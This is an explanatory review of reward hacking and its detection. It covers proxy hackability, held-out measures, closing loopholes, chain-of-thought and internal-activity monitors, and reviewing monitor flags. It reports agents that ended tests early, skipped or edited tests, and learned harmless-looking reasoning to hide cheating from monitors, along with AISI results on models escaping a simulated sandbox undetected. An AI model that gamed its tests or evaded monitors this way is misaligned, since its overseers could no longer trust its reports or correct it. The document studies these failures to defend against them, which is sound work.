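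The proxy that ignores the kitchen is unhackable if the robot's policy must be deterministic, but it becomes hackable if the policy can be random. A robot that cleans only the kitchen has a true return of 1 and a proxy return of 0. A robot that cleans the attic in half of its rollouts and otherwise does nothing has a return of 0.5 on both measures. Switching from the first policy to the second therefore raises the proxy return while halving the true return.

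Skalse and colleagues published a proof that, for any finite set of policies, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a condition in this theorem, because the original version fails in some cases, such as when the set contains only two policies. If the true reward ranks one of the two above the other, a proxy that is not constant must either rank them the same way, which makes it equivalent to the true reward, or reverse the ranking, which makes it hackable.

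The definition is strict because a single reversed pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if training would never lead from one to the other. It also counts policies with a low proxy return and a high true return, which are often harmless. Skalse and colleagues remark that an agent is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. A hackable proxy therefore need not lead to an exploit in practice. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also calls the definition strict and gets a positive result by comparing only a reference policy with the best policy under a repaired reward.

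Even if developers know that a proxy is hackable, they cannot tell from the reward whether a particular change in behavior is a discovery or an exploit. Suppose the proxy counts only the attic, and the robot switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning the attic. The proxy return rises from 0 to 1. The true return falls from 2 to 1 if the developers value all rooms equally, but rises from 0 to 1 if they care only about the attic. The training data are identical in both cases, so developers need information from outside the reward to distinguish them.

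### Sudden jumps and distance from a trusted policy

A sudden change in behavior might be a warning sign. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) designed nine faulty proxy rewards for simulations of traffic, a pandemic and insulin treatment, and for the Atari game Riverraid. Five led to policies with a lower true reward, and in four of these, the behavior changed abruptly once the neural network exceeded a certain size.

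In one traffic task, the agent controlled a car joining a highway. The designers wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Agents with small networks learned to merge. Those with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, which let the many cars already on the highway drive faster but left its own passengers stuck. Pan and colleagues found such jumps in behavior by comparing networks of different sizes, so the jumps are not direct evidence of what a developer would see within one training run. A jump also doesn't show whether the new behavior is good, since the behavior of seekers in hide-and-seek also changed abruptly when they learned to use ramps.

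Pan and colleagues then tested whether a detector could identify bad policies without access to the true reward. They gave it a trusted policy that people had checked and found acceptable, though not excellent. The detector ran the unknown policy and, at regular intervals, measured the distance between the two policies' action probabilities in the same situation. It used either the average or the range of these distances as a suspicion score.

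The table shows how often each detector scored a randomly chosen problematic policy higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Random guessing would do so 50% of the time.

| Task and fault in the proxy | Problematic policies | Average distance | Range of distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, wrong weights | 7 of 10 | 81% | 76% |
| Merging, speed measured only near the merge | 9 of 16 | 75% | 57% |
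| Merging, speed in place of commute time | 7 of 23 | 55% | 71% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 9 of 12 | 89% | 74% |
| Pandemic, political cost ignored | 6 of 13 | 60% | 88% |

Neither detector worked well on every task, and the samples are small. In the first row, 81% means the detector ranked 17 of 21 possible pairs correctly.

A more basic problem is that these detectors measure how much a policy differs from a trusted one. A policy must differ from a mediocre trusted policy to greatly improve on it, so a discovery could also get a high suspicion score. The experiment could not show how often this happens because it had no separate group of valid but unusual policies. One of the researchers labeled the policies by their true reward, and the team left out those that seemed ambiguous.

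Riverraid would have been a better test, but the detector experiment covered only traffic and the pandemic. In Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded the plane for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Agents with larger networks typically learned to maneuver skillfully, shot less and scored well in the ordinary game, which is an unusual but valid way to play. Other agents exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the simulation continued. A useful detector would accept the first behavior and flag the second.

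The pandemic task also shows how much the line between discovery and exploit depends on what designers choose to penalize. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier than smaller ones, which kept both hospital use and average restrictions low. The true reward penalized the early restrictions because strict rules are unpopular when few people are visibly ill. A designer who cared only about health and the economy might have called the same policy a discovery.

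### Measures that training never uses

Developers can also track a held-out measure, a score that reflects what they want but is never part of the reward. In StarCraft, the win rate exposed agents that were farming regenerating shields. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviews 373 studies and argues that optimization can expose a mismatch between a proxy and an independently measured target, but cautions that symptoms alone do not identify the cause. For example, if the reward rises while a held-out score falls, the agent may have found an exploit, or the held-out test may cover different skills.

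A held-out measure doesn't penalize unusual solutions if it scores the result rather than the method. Win rate, for example, counts an unusual victory the same as any other. Agreement with experts would be a poor measure, because AlphaGo Zero scored worse on it than a network it beat.

However, an agent can cheat more and still improve on a held-out measure. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained language models on programming tasks with tests that the models could game. After ordinary reinforcement learning, one model gamed the tests 56.9% of the time, up from 3.8%. Its success rate on held-out tests also rose, from 31.6% to 37.1%. This rise seems to conflict with the paper's description of its training curves, in which true performance on this task falls below its starting level. If the final figures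 are right, a developer watching only the held-out score would have seen an improvement.

Developers can also weaken a held-out test by using it to choose among runs. Suppose 80% of training runs end in an exploit, and the test rejects 95% of those runs and passes 95% of the others. A team that retrains until a run passes will end up with an exploiting policy about 17% of the time. The more times the team is willing to retrain, the more likely it is to keep an exploiting policy that passed the test.

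### Closing the suspected loophole

If developers suspect a particular loophole, they can close it and see whether the strategy still works. They can rescore finished solutions under corrected rules, or repeat some of the training to see what the agent learns instead.

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI used both kinds of evidence in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They trained language models to repair or extend software until all its tests passed. While they were training what was then OpenAI's most advanced model, two exploits spread to nearly every environment. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other made the testing software skip tests. The researchers fixed the flaws while training continued, and the rate of each exploit soon dropped sharply.

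In a separate experiment with a less advanced model, the researchers deliberately let the agent edit the tests, although its instructions forbade this. They counted a solution as cheating if it passed every test but failed at least one after they undid the agent's changes to the tests. This check misses other exploits, such as programs that store the expected answers, but the researchers found by inspection that editing the tests was the exploit the agent learned most easily.

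This check does not depend on how unusual a solution looks, so a bizarre program that works will still pass when someone restores the original tests. The study did not test such programs separately, but its design gives no reason to expect the check to reject them. The check could wrongly reject a solution that corrected a faulty test, though the instructions in this experiment ruled that out.

In other environments, closing a loophole may not show whether a strategy is a discovery or an exploit. In hide-and-seek, correcting the physics that made box riding possible would have shown what the strategy depended on, but not whether the designers should have accepted it.

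Someone must also think of the right loophole to test for. The flaws in AlphaEvolve's verifiers were hard to anticipate, and repeating a long training run for every possible flaw would take a lot of compute. Saving the successful rollouts and scoring them again whenever someone thinks of a new loophole takes less. This works for a finished program or proof, but it is less useful for a game, where a change in the rules can alter everything that follows.

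### Reading the model's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they act. A monitor that reads this reasoning has evidence about why the model did something, which the other tests don't provide. A discovery and an exploit may both involve a strange method, but the reasons the model writes down for using it are likely to differ.

Baker and colleagues used GPT-4o, a weaker model than the one in training, to monitor the agent for signs that it was passing or skipping tests without doing the work. One version of the monitor received only the agent's actions and final output, while the other also received its reasoning. The researchers could find the two widespread exploits afterwards with a simple text search, which let them calculate each monitor's recall, the share of these exploits it had flagged.

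| Measure | Actions only | Actions and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, ending the program early | 40% | 93% |
| Recall, skipping tests | 80% | 97% |
| Recall, both exploits | 60% | 95% |
| Share of flags that matched one of the two exploits | 81% | 77% |

Reading the reasoning therefore cut the share of missed exploits from 40% to 5%. The last row understates the monitors' accuracy, because they were looking for any kind of cheating and their flags included other real exploits. The monitor also caught tricks that worked on only one problem, which are harder for people to notice in a small sample. But the main results do not show how often it flagged unusual but honest solutions.

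Baker and colleagues then added the monitor's output to the reward, again using the less advanced model. The agent had to pass the tests without being flagged by a monitor that read only its reasoning. At first, the agent produced more honest solutions with no increase in cheating. Over the whole run, it cheated less than an agent trained without the monitor. However, it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor's recall fell to nearly zero because the agent had learned to write harmless-looking reasoning before cheating.

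They also tried using the monitor only as a filter. For each problem, each agent wrote solutions until the monitor accepted one, up to a limit of 32. Midway through training, the monitor often rejected all 32 solutions from the agent that had never trained against it, which would at least have alerted the developers. The agent trained against the monitor could always produce a solution that the monitor accepted, but from about a quarter of the way through training, a rapidly growing share of its accepted solutions were cheats.

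*When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* reproduced the hidden cheating in open models, so the effect is not limited to OpenAI's internal systems. Baker and colleagues recommend leaving the model's reasoning out of the reward and using it for monitoring instead. Even then, they say, developers who fix only the loopholes the monitor finds may gradually favor exploits it cannot detect, though they had not observed this.

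Reasoning is also becoming less reliable as evidence. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published results from its pre-release tests of new models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

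凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The limit for models AISI had tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Newer models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they still had difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions, so the result does not show how often models do it in ordinary use.

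AISI also instructed models to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off escaped undetected in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of all test episodes, so it escaped undetected in about 16% overall. The monitor caught almost all escapes that required the most complex actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend toward more undetected escapes will reverse by itself.

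Reinforcement learning may make models harder to monitor even if developers never reward them for hiding anything. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, found that such training can increase a model's control over its written reasoning. Better initial training on text also improved models' ability to solve problems without written reasoning. The researchers call both abilities imperfect measures of how hard a model is to monitor, but they expect monitoring through written reasoning to become harder as models improve. A model that doesn't need written reasoning can reach a discovery or an exploit without leaving an explanation of how it did so.

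AISI has also built a monitor for cheating and revised it several times to reduce false alarms. AISI estimated how much cheating the monitor missed by testing it on examples that people had identified by hand. Because the monitor may still miss some cases, AISI treats its counts as lower bounds. Testing a monitor on known cheating does not show whether it would flag a new, valid solution as cheating.

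### Internal representations

A neural network's internal activity may contain evidence that does not appear in its output. Beigi and colleagues looked for such evidence in the reward model by training two systems against each other. The Hacker, a language model, is trained to earn a high reward without being detected. The Auditor reads the reward model's activity just before that model produces a score, and estimates the probability that an answer is genuinely good.

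The Auditor needs examples of both kinds. Its good examples are answers that people preferred, which the researchers checked against separate measures of quality. Its bad examples come from the Hacker, but some high-scoring Hacker answers may be good, so the researchers select the suspicious ones with

S = (1 − C) · G

G is the amount by which the Hacker's answer outscores the answer people preferred, divided by the score gap between the preferred and rejected answers. C measures how similar two directions are in the reward model's internal activity, one from the rejected answer to the preferred one and the other from the rejected answer to the Hacker's. It is close to 1 if the directions are similar.

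Suppose the rejected answer scores 1, the preferred answer 2 and the Hacker's answer 4, so G is 2. The suspicion score S is then 0.2 if C is 0.9, and 1.6 if C is 0.2. The answer with a C of 0.2 earns far more reward than the preferred one and differs from the rejected answer in an unfamiliar way. It could be an exploit, or it could be better for a reason people had not considered. The selection rule could therefore teach the Auditor to treat some discoveries as exploits.

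Beigi and colleagues tested the Auditor on 500 genuine answers and 500 exploits, all with high rewards.

| Source of the score | Average for genuine answers | Average for exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4 reading the text | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| Auditor | 0.89 | 0.21 |

The reward model's final score hardly distinguished the two groups, partly because the researchers had chosen answers with similar rewards. The Auditor separated them well using the same network's internal activity. But the genuine answers again came from answers that people had preferred, so the test does not show how the Auditor would classify an unforeseen solution.

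Another experiment comes closer to answering that question. The researchers chose genuine answers that lay in an unusual direction and exploits that lay in the usual one. An Auditor that had learned only to distrust unusual directions would have failed this test, but the probability that the Auditor ranked a genuine answer above an exploit fell only from 82% to 79%. This is evidence that it detects more than unusual directions, although people had already recognized the genuine answers as good.

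The Auditor was much less reliable on unfamiliar kinds of exploit. The equivalent figure was only 55% to 62% between programming and the other two tasks, which involved flattering users and writing overly long answers. An Auditor trained on known exploits may therefore miss a new kind, which is where developers most need help.

Beigi and colleagues also used the Auditor during training, multiplying the reward by A^γ, where A is the Auditor's probability that the answer is genuine and γ sets how severe the penalty is. With γ = 2, an answer the Auditor rates at 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward, while one rated at 0.21 keeps about 4%. With this method, the model described above gamed the tests on the programming task 18.4% of the time, compared with 56.9% without it, and solved slightly more held-out problems.

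This looks better than Baker and colleagues' result, perhaps because the Auditor had trained against an opponent that tried to fool it. But the model still gamed the tests almost five times as often as before reinforcement learning. The Auditor also stayed fixed during this stage, so a longer run would give the model more time to find exploits the Auditor misses.

### Penalizing flags or reviewing them

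Even an accurate monitor can suppress many rare discoveries. Suppose that 100,000 successful rollouts include 1,000 exploits, 100 discoveries and 98,900 ordinary solutions. A monitor that flags 95% of the exploits, half of the discoveries and 1% of the ordinary solutions will flag 1,989 rollouts, of which 950 are exploits, 50 are discoveries and 989 are ordinary solutions.

This monitor would do very well on a standard test even though it flags half of all discoveries. It catches 95% of exploits and flags only 1% of ordinary work. Discoveries are so rare that including them raises the false-alarm rate only to 1.05%, so developers would have to measure them separately to find the problem.

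The developers could cancel the reward for every flagged rollout, or have a person decide which ones keep their reward. The table shows how many rollouts of each kind would still earn a reward.

| Response to flags | Exploits | Discoveries | Ordinary solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 1,000 | 100 | 98,900 |
| Cancel the reward for every flag | 50 | 50 | 97,911 |
| Review by a person who is always right | 50 | 100 | 98,900 |
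| Review by a person who is right 90% of the time | 145 | 95 | 98,801 |

Canceling every flagged reward removes most of the exploits and lowers the ratio of exploits to discoveries from 10:1 to 1:1. A monitor can therefore change whether training favors exploits or discoveries, unlike a higher temperature or an entropy bonus.

But rewarding only unflagged successes can also train the agent to avoid discoveries. Suppose an unflagged success earns 1 and everything else earns 0. If the monitor flags half of discoveries and 1% of ordinary successes, a discovery earns 0.5 on average and an ordinary success earns 0.99. The average over all rollouts is about 0.98 times the share that succeed. Once more than about 51% of rollouts succeed, a discovery earns less than average, and the update makes discoveries rarer. If the monitor always flags certain kinds of discovery, training discourages those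 kinds from the start.

If the 50 missed exploits share a feature that the monitor cannot detect, training will favor them over the exploits it catches, because they always earn the full reward. Suppose that 900 of a later 1,000 exploits have this feature and the monitor flags the other 100. The developers would see flagged exploits fall from 950 to 100, although the agent was exploiting the task as often as before.

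Human review protects more discoveries but takes time. At five minutes per flag, 1,989 flags would take about 166 hours. The reviewer must also be very accurate, because the monitor flags 19 exploits for every discovery. A person who is right 90% of the time would approve 45 of the flagged discoveries but also 95 of the flagged exploits. The reviewer would approve more discoveries than exploits only with an error rate below 5%. That accuracy may be difficult to reach when ideas are truly new. Dharna and colleagues mention algorithms whose proposed scientific experiments were at first dismissed as impossible but later validated.

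Reviewers could save time by grouping similar flags, since one loophole can account for hundreds of exploits. They could also use the flags to find flaws in the environment and leave the monitor's judgments out of the reward, as Baker and colleagues did with their most advanced model. Once developers fix a loophole, exploiting it no longer earns a reward, even in rollouts that the monitor misses, while discoveries that don't depend on the loophole are still rewarded. Until then, the exploit still earns a reward, so this approach works best when reviewers are fast and the exploit does little damage.

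To choose between these responses, developers need to know how often their monitor flags discoveries. They could test it on a mix of past solutions that designers found surprising but later accepted, and exploits that earn similar rewards and are just as unlikely under the reference policy. A monitor that detects only strangeness would do no better than chance at telling the two apart. If the monitor flagged about half of discoveries, measuring that rate to within 10 percentage points at 95% confidence would require about 100 discoveries, which in this example is every discovery in 100,000 successful rollouts.
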